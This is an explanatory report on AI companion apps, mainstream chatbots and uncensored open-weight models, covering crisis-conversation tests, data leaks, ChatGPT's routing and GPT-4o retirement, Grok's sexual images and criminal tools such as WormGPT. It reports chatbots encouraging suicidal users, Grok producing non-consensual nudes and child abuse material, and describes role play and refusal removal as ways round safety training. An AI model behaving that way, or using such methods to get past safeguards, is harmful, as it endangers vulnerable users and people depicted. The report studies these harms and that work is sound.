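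The general models also had an easier task, because nobody asked them to play a character. Role play is a known way to weaken a model's safety training, so ChatGPT would probably have done worse in this test if it had been playing a crime boss. The test compares services as people normally use them, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the platforms' models and how much from the role play.

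All ten general models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced several of them. The platforms have presumably changed their models too. The researchers also tested isolated questions, whereas many people talk to a character for hours or months. A long conversation can make a chatbot less cautious, and it can reveal that the user is in danger when no single question would.

### Long conversations with users in crisis

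*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems in longer conversations. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people at risk of suicide, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. It played each person at two stages, once with suicidal thoughts but no plan and once with an explicit plan. The simulated users held 20-turn conversations with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. The team ran ten conversations for each combination of person, stage and chatbot, 960 in all.

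A second language model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, discouraging professional help or presenting suicide as peaceful. It also recorded seven protective ones, such as referring the user to a crisis service. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

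| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps did worse when the danger was greater. Replika's average rose from 6.0 harmful instances per conversation to 18.0 when the user had a plan, and the Best Friend character's rose from 10.6 to 21.2, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Even when the user had a plan, the companion apms made a crisis referral in only 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general assistants. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika replied as if wishing her good night.

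The companion apps often responded warmly and without judgment, but some of their worst replies were affectionate, so a kind tone didn't mean a reply was safe. Grok, a general assistant, recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companion apps. This shows that general assistants aren't automatically safer.

These conversations took place between May and July 2026, months after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, so the results are relevant to teenagers who remain on the site and whom it treats as adults. With the simulated 13-year-old who had a plan, the companion apps averaged 16.0 harmful instances per conversation, compared with 6.2 for the general assistants.

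The six simulated users may not behave like real ones, and all had Singaporean backgrounds and ways of speaking, which may confuse some chatbots more than others. Six outside experts reviewed the behaviour definitions, but the published validation doesn't compare the judge's verdicts on the conversations with human ones. Two of the experts disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which the team then revised. This behaviour accounted for the largest single increase among companion apps at the planning stage, but without it the Best Friend character would still have averaged about 16 harmful instances. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.5, and the researchers acknowledge that a single judge may favour one company's style.

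Liao and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI was dangerous for a person in crisis, even though it was among the safer platforms in the earlier test. The main gap for migration is that they tested none of the less restricted platforms, so they can't show whether that person would fare worse on Janitor AI or Chub AI. But a user in crisis who moved from ChatGPT or Claude to a companion app would probably lose a good deal of protection.

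### Leaks of intimate chats

A test of replies can't measure what happens to the conversation afterwards. In September 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.AI, which offered "uncensored" sexual partners. The breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024). Many of the addresses appeared to contain the user's real name, according to 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, so a stranger could connect a person to a sexual fantasy.

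The hacker told 404 Media that Muah.AI was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and that finding its weaknesses took little time. The site's administrator accused competitors of sponsoring the attack. Muah.AI had assured users that it encrypted their communications, according to Deccan Herald. Seewa AI had made a similar promise, which The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found to be false.

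Other sites exposed data without any skilled attack. Two apps from one Hong Kong company, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, left millions of intimate messages from more than 400,000 users on an unprotected server, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025). According to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*, anyone with the link could see messages, photos, IP addresses and how much some users had spent from late August to mid-September 2025.

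In April 2026, a breach at MyLovely.AI, a site for sexual chat and images, exposed 106,300 accounts, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026). The leak included 113,000 explicit prompts, many linked to user IDs, as Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* reports.

Such weaknesses appear to be common. The security firm Oversecured examined 17 companion apps on Google Play and found a possible way to access stored conversations in ten of them, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026). The apps had more than 150 million users between them. The audit didn't establish that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

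Leaks aren't limited to companion apps. Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that claims 50 million users, exposed hundreds of millions of messages, some of them about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Staying on Character.AI doesn't guarantee privacy either, since adults' chats will pass to the buyer if the court approves the sale (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale*).

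These cases show that a leak from a companion app can have worse consequences than one from a general app, because people tell a sexual or romantic companion things that a blackmailer could use. A user who quits stops seeing harmful replies, but the site may keep everything they wrote and leak it later. The cases don't show whether companion apps leak more often than general ones, and none of the reports gives the number of victims who had come from a filtered service.

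### Characters that sexualise minors

Some of the leaked prompts described the sexual abuse of children. Neowin's *AI fantasy chatbots leak explicit user data, including child sexual abuse messages* reports that the security firm UpGuard found similar material on misconfigured servers that exposed users' role play to the open web. For its 2025 report *Character Flaws*, Graphika searched the public catalogues of five character platforms for characters active on January 31 of that year. It found more than 10,000 that creators had labelled as sexualised minors or that offered sexual role play involving minors.

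Nearly all of the sexualised child characters were on Chub AI, which had 7,140 labelled as sexualised underage girls and around 4,000 labelled as minors for use in explicit or implied abuse scenarios. The analysts found just over 100 across Character.AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and Janitor AI. Chub AI's total is roughly twenty times what Fortune's reporters had counted there a year earlier, but the methods differed, so the number may not have grown that much.

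The difference between platforms is too large to dismiss, but part of it may reflect how creators label their characters. Graphika searched for particular terms, and creators on stricter sites have more reason to hide what a character is for. The analysts didn't chat with any of these characters, so they couldn't tell whether each one behaved as labeled.

The number of characters is also a poor guide to how much people use them. Several of the Chub AI characters in the report had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats. One Janitor AI scenario that Graphika placed in the same category had 4.5 million. A platform with a few dozen such characters could expose more people to them than one with thousands. Someone who wants this material will find it most easily on Chub AI, but someone who switches platforms for other reasons could come across it on a larger site.

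The test of 16 platforms would largely miss this harm. Child characters scored about 0.10 below their platform's average, so they seemed safer than others. The researchers reasoned that child characters have to be non-sexual, but Graphika's counts contradict this. A stock question about fraud or hacking also doesn't reveal that a character exists for sexual role play as a child.

Graphika's other findings are less favourable to Character.AI, the stricter platform. People in online communities that promote eating disorders and self-harm were building characters to encourage them, including anorexia "coaches", and they mostly discussed using Character.AI to do it. Its filter on sexual content did little to stop them. Hateful or extremist characters were rare, with no more than 50 on any of the five platforms.

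The posts that Graphika analysed from eight Reddit communities, including CharacterAIrunaways, also point to migration. Recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions were one of the five main themes. Members of the communities for adult role play agreed that minors shouldn't be on such platforms, but disagreed about whether characters should be allowed to portray minors sexually. When eSafety brought up its child protection requirements with Chub AI, the service withdrew from Australia.

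## ChatGPT and Grok: tightening and loosening a mainstream assistant

Most people use ChatGPT or Grok to get answers or finish a task, but some also use them for companionship and sex. Their developers, OpenAI and xAI, took opposite approaches to this in 2025. In July xAI introduced sexually explicit chatbots, while in September OpenAI began moving emotional conversations to more cautious models. But OpenAI soon promised erotica for adults and then shelved the plan, and xAI restricted Grok after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

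### Routing sensitive conversations

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users loved its warmth, though OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but restored GPT-4o within days after users protested.

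OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a request before answering. In OpenAI's tests, they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted jailbreaks better.

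In late September, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that a test was under way. He said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Routing works as a filter even without a refusal, because users don't get the reply their chosen model would have given. Turley's description, "sensitive and emotional topics", covers much more than acute distress. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its affectionate replies could presumably trigger the switch with an affectionate message, and might notice only that the tone had changed.

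OpenAI had some evidence that its newer models were safer. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to the default model had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. According to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide, and from 50% to 97% in conversations that showed excessive attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests, and the figures describe the updated model rather than the routing system. The results still suggest that some users who resented the newer models were getting safer answers from them.

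### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share applied to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025, it would be 800,000 people. This figure excludes anyone who had already given up on GPT-4o, or on ChatGPT, during four months of routing.

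The retirement was at most partly a safety measure. Several wrongful death lawsuits mention GPT-4o, as Entrepreneur reports, but OpenAI hadn't linked its decision to them. Users lost GPT-4o's personality as well as any responses its successors wouldn't give, so the protest can't be read simply as opposition to a filter.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from only 381 accounts, during the first nine days of the protest in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many objected to how OpenAI had made the change. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights, though the analysis could establish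 only an association.

Wu followed the same hashtag for eight months, until the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts with a clear demand, 42% included a demand that OpenAI keep or restore GPT-4o, and 21% included objections to routing, safety restrictions or similar interference with how the model behaved. Some posts included both. Only 2.3% of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them.

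That last figure, 2.3%, describes what protesters wrote about and can't be used to estimate the share of users who moved. The hashtag attracted people who wanted to keep what they had, and someone who had settled on another service had less reason to use it. In addition, a language model sorted the posts and left 23% of them without a main theme, and Wu had not yet finished checking the model's reliability.

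### Where GPT-4o's users went

The best evidence of users actually moving comes from *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people with companions on general-purpose chatbots. The researchers analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. The data are from October to December 2025, after GPT-5's launch and the routing test but before GPT-4o's final retirement.

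According to the paper, six of the 13 interviewees had moved a companion away from ChatGPT. Two went to Grok, one each to Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, and one to a model on their own computer. They generally copied over their records of the relationship and instructions for how the companion should behave. One reported that the companion still said the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that a companion would really be the same after a move.

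Safety restrictions disrupted these relationships but rarely ended them. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which people tended to abandon a technology once it became harder to use. Their sample partly explains the difference, because they recruited through communities of people with AI companions, where someone who had quit after a few cold replies would be hard to find. The interviews show that committed users will go to considerable trouble to continue, but not how many casual users stopped.

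Some users moved to services that were no less restricted. PC Gamer (2026) reported that in February 2026, users advising one another on where to move their companions recommended Claude more often than other options. Claude has extensive filters of its own. Later that year, Liao and colleagues ran simulated crisis conversations in which Claude did slightly better than ChatGPT's model, so a person who left ChatGPT for Claude probably gave up little protection. Grok did far worse than either, so moving to it could be dangerous for someone in crisis. Three of Lee and colleagues' interviewees praised Grok for its relative lack of restrictions.

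Smaller services also tried to recruit GPT-4o's users. Particle News, a news digest, mentions a copycat called just4o.chat that offered to import people's saved memories. The companion app Nastia advertised "no filters" in its *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*. These offers show that companies saw a market, but they aren't reliable evidence of how many people accepted. OpenAI's 0.1% figure doesn't show who left either, because it counts choices within ChatGPT.

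### A promise of erotica for verified adults

OpenAI was meanwhile planning to loosen another restriction. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that in October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow more starting in December, "like erotica for verified adults". Altman conceded that stricter rules had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people. OpenAI would not loosen the rules for users having a mental health crisis, whom it would treat "very differently".

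Critics of the plan included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Altman replied with an argument about adults' freedom. He said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society restricts R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He was also aware of the commercial appeal. Two months earlier, 404 Media notes, he had told an interviewer that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet, and agreed that one would apparently increase the time people spent on ChatGPT.

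OpenAI postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In March it delayed it again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time" (eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*). Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and found this difficult to reverse reliably. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Wei and colleagues had suspected a similar side effect on character platforms, where adult characters gave more unsafe answers even on subjects other than sex.

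OpenAI's advisers feared that sexual conversations would lead to unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Events at Grok also alarmed them, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

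OpenAI had not formally cancelled the plan by September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had no launch date and that ChatGPT still refused requests for explicit sexual content. OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

### Telling adults from minors

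Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but OpenAI relied on software that predicts a user's age rather than on identity documents. The Next Web puts the software's error rate at about 10%, and Axios puts it at more than 10%. Neither reports whether the software mainly mistook adults for minors or minors for adults.

Suppose that one user in ten is a minor (an invented figure) and that the software misclassifies about 10% of minors and adults alike. Among 1,000 users, it would admit 10 of the 100 minors to adult content and shut out 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the 180 people it placed under the rules for minors would be adults. With 800 million users, the same proportions would mean 8 million minors with access to erotica and 72 million adults without it.

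OpenAI could set the software to treat doubtful cases as minors, which would admit fewer children but shut out more adults. Those adults would have to prove their age or go elsewhere, so a check that protects minors better can also cause more migration. An identity document would settle many doubtful cases, but some people won't want to hand one over before a sexual conversation.

OpenAI has since used age prediction mainly to add restrictions. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a separate version that doesn't use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). A mistake in age prediction does less harm here than it would with an adult mode, because a teenager whom the software misses gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still refuses explicit requests. But two months later, Common Sense Media, an American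 non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the teen version and found that its protections didn't work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

### Grok's sexual images and the restrictions that followed

xAI began from the opposite position. Elon Musk's company offers Grok both as a separate app and within X, Musk's social network. A month after it introduced its sexually explicit chatbots, 44 state attorneys general urged the company, along with Meta and OpenAI, to keep such content to a minimum, according to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*.

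People soon used Grok to generate naked images of X users without their consent, as Novak (2026) recounts in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*. Axios reports that Grok also generated illegal child sexual abuse material when users asked for it, and that users could still make sexual images of people without their consent after xAI issued a safety fix.

Novak obtained complaints about Grok from the US Federal Trade Commission through a freedom of information request. The agency had 873 complaints that mentioned the chatbot and released 153 of them. Many were about usage limits or cancelling a subscription, but some show how customers experienced the tighter rules.

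A user in Minnesota complained in May 2026 that Grok had begun to block nearly every video request. When the user retried images and prompts that had worked in earlier weeks, Grok blocked them every time. "This feels like a bait and switch," the user concluded. A user in New Jersey, who had used Grok for creative writing since December, complained that it now refused to write a kidnapping into a story and lectured them about morality. A user in Texas wanted to make "100% uncensored" deepfakes but insisted that they never wanted to abuse anything.

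One complaint, by contrast, alleged that Grok had produced disturbing images without a prompt, including images of a child being harmed and of the user without clothes. As on Character.AI, people objected both to what the filter blocked and to what it let through.

The complaints can't show how common either experience was, because nobody has verified them and the agency released fewer than a fifth. One customer mentioned a "mass cancellation" that was supposedly why their bank agreed to a refund. Even if that was true, it wouldn't show whether the other customers left over the filter, the price or the usage limits, or where they went.

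They do show a drawback of loosening a filter and later tightening it. The Minnesota user had paid for something that worked and then lost it, much as Replika's subscribers had.

### The case for keeping adults on a large service

Altman defended adult content on grounds of freedom. Another defence, suggested by the evidence on the platforms users move to, is that if ChatGPT refuses them, some users will go to smaller companies that get less scrutiny. Many adults want this material. A Brigham Young University survey cited by Axios found that about one in five American adults has chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that if the large companies retreated, the market would open to "less corporatized, more entrepreneurial players".

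Large providers can offer protections that those companies often lack. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to distress, whereas the couple behind AICHIKI read flagged conversations themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). When users leave, these protections no longer cover their most sensitive conversations. On this argument, a provider should allow erotica for consenting adults so that it can still notice when one of them is suicidal or asks for something illegal.

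Keeping vulnerable people on a mainstream assistant helps them only if its protections work. OpenAI's own tests show progress, but problems with its version for teenagers and with its age prediction raise doubts. Grok's poor results in Liao and colleagues' test are a clearer warning. Grok is a large mainstream assistant with permissive rules, but keeping a vulnerable person there seems to achieve little.

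Allowing some adult content also wouldn't keep every user. OpenAI intended to keep blocking certain categories, so people who wanted those would still have a reason to leave. Some users of Grok demanded fewer limits even though it was already more permissive than its main rivals. The adults most likely to stay are those who want fairly ordinary erotica, and they may not be the ones who face the greatest danger elsewhere.

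### More exposure for people who would have stayed

Opponents reply that a permissive default reaches everyone on the service, and most of them would never have gone looking for an alternative. Extending the formula for net exposure shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of users who would move if the service refused them. Their exposure to harmful content is h_m on the receiving platform and would be h_p if they stayed on a more permissive mainstream service. Let d be the rise in exposure that the looser rules cause for everyone else. Loosening lowers total exposure only if

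w × (h_m − h_p) > (1 − w) × d

Suppose h_m is 0.65, as in the earlier examples, and h_p is 0.25. If 2% of users would otherwise move, loosening helps only while d is below about 0.008. Those who stay start from 0.15 in the same examples, so a rise of little more than 5% from that level would cancel the benefit. If 20% would otherwise move, d could be as high as 0.10. The formula counts only harmful content, so erotica that an adult wants does not count by itself.

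Nobody has measured w for either assistant. OpenAI never launched its adult mode, so its effect on usage can't be examined, and the sources on Grok don't show where the users of its sexual companions came from. ChatGPT's record gives some support to those who expect w to be small. When OpenAI imposed routing and withdrew a beloved model, users protested loudly, but there is no sign that they left en masse. However, many people need ChatGPT for work and could keep using it while moving only their intimate conversations elsewhere. Total usage would then hardly change, even though the riskiest conversations had moved to other platforms.

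The design of the looser rules affects d. OpenAI planned to require adults to pass an age check before they got erotica, so other users might have noticed little difference. Most of the extra exposure would have come from minors misidentified as adults and from any weakening of the model's other protections. The reply is therefore more persuasive against permissive settings that anyone can use than against an adult mode with a reliable age check, which OpenAI didn't have.

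Grok's record counts heavily against permissive image tools, because the formula understates the harm they do. It covers only a service's users, but a person shown in a fake nude may never have used Grok. Some people who made such images might otherwise have used a specialised site, but on X they had the tool, the photographs and an audience in one place. The people pictured did not benefit from those users staying with a mainstream provider.

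## Uncensored open-weight models and the services built on them

A person who leaves ChatGPT for Grok or Janitor AI still depends on a company, which may have few rules but can add more, close an account or give its records to a court. Downloading an open-weight model and running it on one's own computer removes that dependence. No classifier checks the request or the reply, no record need exist outside the user's machine, and there is no account to ban. The only safety filter left is the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and in an uncensored model someone has removed most of them.

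The developer can't correct a downloaded model later, because the copy on the user's disk doesn't change. This permanence attracts some people. Replika's subscribers and GPT-4o's admirers lost a companion because a company changed it, which can't happen to a model on one's own computer. The chats also can't leak from a careless website, as Muah.AI's did. But if the user becomes suicidal, no operator can notice or suggest a crisis line, and the harm won't appear in any company's figures.

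Other people use uncensored models through an app or website, whose operator could filter content, log conversations and ban users. These services choose from the same free models as the hobbyists.

### 3,471 models and 8,164 copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, is the most detailed survey of these models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers.

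Until late 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. A free tool then automated most of the work, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people and groups who had made at least one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, though 61% of them published only one.

Other counts differ because they define an uncensored model differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 11,000, including compressed versions. The comparable figure from 10a Labs, which includes copies, merged models and a few harmful datasets, is 12,360. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 on the site in July 2026, counting only models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

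10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document processing made up 16% each. Only 92 were for sexual role play or storytelling, which suggests that most people who want these use a ready-made service.

The researchers used a language model to classify the applications, and it labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious. That category is broader than crime, because it includes content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as hacking, fraud and malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. These are shares of projects, not users, and most of the projects are obscure, with an average of about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Criminals also have good reason not to publish their tools. The percentages are rough, since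 nobody checked the model's labels against human ones.

### Why removing one upload does little

If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, the copies remain on other people's accounts. Many are also on Ollama, a separate service that lets users install a model with a single command. According to 10a Labs, only 24% of the people who make uncensored models also publish copies, so banning a maker does not stop most of the copying. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models.

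Suppose that hosting sites find and delete each upload with probability q, independently of the rest. A model with n copies then survives somewhere with probability

1 − q^(n+1)

If each upload of a model independently has an 80% chance of being removed (an invented figure), at least one upload survives 49% of the time when there are two copies besides the original, and 89% of the time when there are nine. A host that searched for all the copies at once would remove the model more often, but it can't delete copies on other sites or on someone's disk, and anyone with the file can upload it again.

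Copying uncensored models is much more concentrated than making them. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, and the largest alone published 36%. 10a Labs therefore argues that action against a few copiers would reduce supply more than action against the same number of makers. That is true of the copies that exist now, but the leading copiers use partly automated systems and take requests, so others could probably replace them. One of the three publishes more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored, so banning it would mostly remove ordinary models.

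One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs reports that these copies persist further downstream but doesn't give a count, so it is unclear how much the removal reduced supply.

How easy a model is to install may matter more than how many models are uploaded. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models, when Ollama was becoming easier to use. One family of models available on Ollama by default is used in 30% of the applications.

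### Downloads are not users

In December 2026, people published more than 1,000 variations of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B within a week of its release, some of them uncensored. The uncensored versions had already passed 10 million downloads, according to Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026). The most popular had about 4.3 million. In August, *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) had described uncensored versions of an earlier model, Qwen 3.8, spreading in the same way.

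For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, or about 38 million a week. Cumulative downloads of all the leading open models it tracked reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Most of those downloads were of models that still had their trained refusals.

These download figures count requests for files, not people. Automated systems inflate the count by fetching the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers makes the count too low. Even an exact number of users wouldn't show how many had left a filtered service, since someone can try an uncensored model out of curiosity and still use ChatGPT at work.

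### How much of the use is role play

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, gives a better view of what people do with open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from this traffic. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of all tokens. Role play made up about 52% of the open models' tokens, and programming 15% to 20%.

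The researchers suggest that open models attract role play because content filters often constrain them less. They can't confirm this from the data, because OpenRouter recorded which model a customer chose but not why. Customers may also have chosen open models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt to a character. The role-play category covers role-playing games and some creative dialogue as well as adult content. An automatic classifier assigned prompts to it based on their first 1,000 characters, using a sample of about 0.25% of traffic from customers who had agreed to this.

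They also found that closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, handled about 70% of role play on OpenRouter in May 2025 and 42% by late in the year. This is consistent with users moving role play from more filtered to less filtered models, but the figures are shares of text and don't track individual users. Newcomers who had never used a closed model could have produced the same shift, and so could a better or cheaper open model. Most open models also still refuse some requests, so the 52% doesn't measure the use of uncensored ones.

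OpenUncensored, which sells access to uncensored models, reported a very different mix. The company analysed 150,292 requests from 157 paying customers, according to Tech Times UK. Programs that write code or carry out other tasks made 54% of the requests, and developers who had built the models into their own software made 34%. Chat, role play and creative writing together made up about 1%.

Part of the gap arises because OpenUncensored counted requests, while OpenRouter's figures are based on the amount of text. OpenUncensored also doesn't store prompts, so it can't tell what the developers' software was for, and some of the 34% could be role-play apps. The company also benefits if its customers look like engineers. Still, the figures suggest that not everyone who wants an uncensored model wants it for sexual role-play or help making a weapon.

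### Venice.ai and the commercial services

Venice.ai is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found. It sells access to 144 models, including both mainstream ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ones it advertises as uncensored. Its uncensored text model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, and a version for role play costs $0.50. CPO Magazine reported that the free version for individual users kept some safeguards, which an $18 monthly subscription removed.

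Venice commissioned the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to build one based on a model from the French company Mistral. Venice reported that the new model refused only 2.2% of test requests. Other people then posted 73 copies on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or Venice's paid interface, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

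The company can still ban a paying customer, but it has no control over someone who runs one of the 73 copies. *Unleashed AI*, a post by the security vendor Certo, reports that forum users have promoted Venice as a "private and uncensored AI" for illicit purposes. Neither this promotion nor the WormGPT imitation shows what most of Venice's customers do. A novelist writing about a murderer might also want an uncensored chatbot.

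Competition is pushing prices down. In October 2026, a company called Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and developers were still rushing to fix their systems when the cheaper version launched.

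### Chatbots that promise political candour

"Uncensored" can also be a political claim. Two entrepreneurs in Omaha, Nebraska, founded Uncensored AI in February 2023, a chatbot that promises unfiltered information on controversial topics. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources, found that the chatbot spread false claims that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged and that Israeli agents killed the activist Charlie Kirk. Thomas and Schumann (2026) also tested it on European subjects for *Uncensored AI*, a Euronews article, and it told them that the Holocaust was a lie and that the European Union rigs its members' elections.

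The chatbot sometimes gave a more thoughtful reply when asked the same question again. Euronews reports that most of the answers were conspiracy theories, often with expletives, but doesn't say how many questions it asked or how often it got each kind of answer.

A lack of refusals alone probably doesn't explain this. A model that never refuses would still tend to repeat the views most common in its training text, which presumably don't include Holocaust denial. The swearing and the habit of calling people "sheep" suggest that someone instructed or trained the chatbot to talk like a conspiracy theorist. Its users may mistake answers with a different slant for unfiltered ones.

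The harm also extends beyond those users. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of the chatbot's claims as though they were evidence. As with Grok's fake nudes, counting only what users encounter on each service would miss most of the people affected.

In another case, removing political restrictions may have given people more information. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects that the government considers sensitive. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on the site anoni.net, describes Interpretic AI's altered version of Qwen3.8-27B. The company asked both versions 113 sensitive political questions in Chinese, and a language model judged 98 of the original's answers censored, compared with four of the altered version's.

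Interpretic AI measured its own product, and as of November 1 anoni.net had found no outside replication. The company warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. But a Chinese reader who wants to know about a banned subject has a legitimate need that the original model doesn't meet. For that reader, the uncensored version may be both franker and safer, since a model running on their own computer doesn't send their questions to anyone.

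### From WormGPT to Luciferus

Criminals were among the first customers for chatbots without restrictions. WormGPT's maker sold it in 2023 as a way to write malicious software without ChatGPT's rules, but soon added restrictions. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that its 23-year-old Portuguese programmer said it was becoming "a more controlled environment" after customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing.

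*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of crime forums by the security company Sophos, found widespread scepticism about this first generation. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of academic research on the market, reports that the services' output mostly wasn't very effective, though one of them earned more than $28,000 in two months. Some sellers also cheat their buyers. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often target inexperienced would-be hackers.

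Several services that advertised their own criminal AI were reselling models built by others. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks traced one new version of WormGPT to xAI's Grok and another to Mistral's Mixtral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The Record quotes Cato's research, which described them as the work of people "skillfully adapting existing LLMs" rather than building new ones. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* reports that Cato also found that Nytheon AI, a dark web service, combined several legitimate open models.

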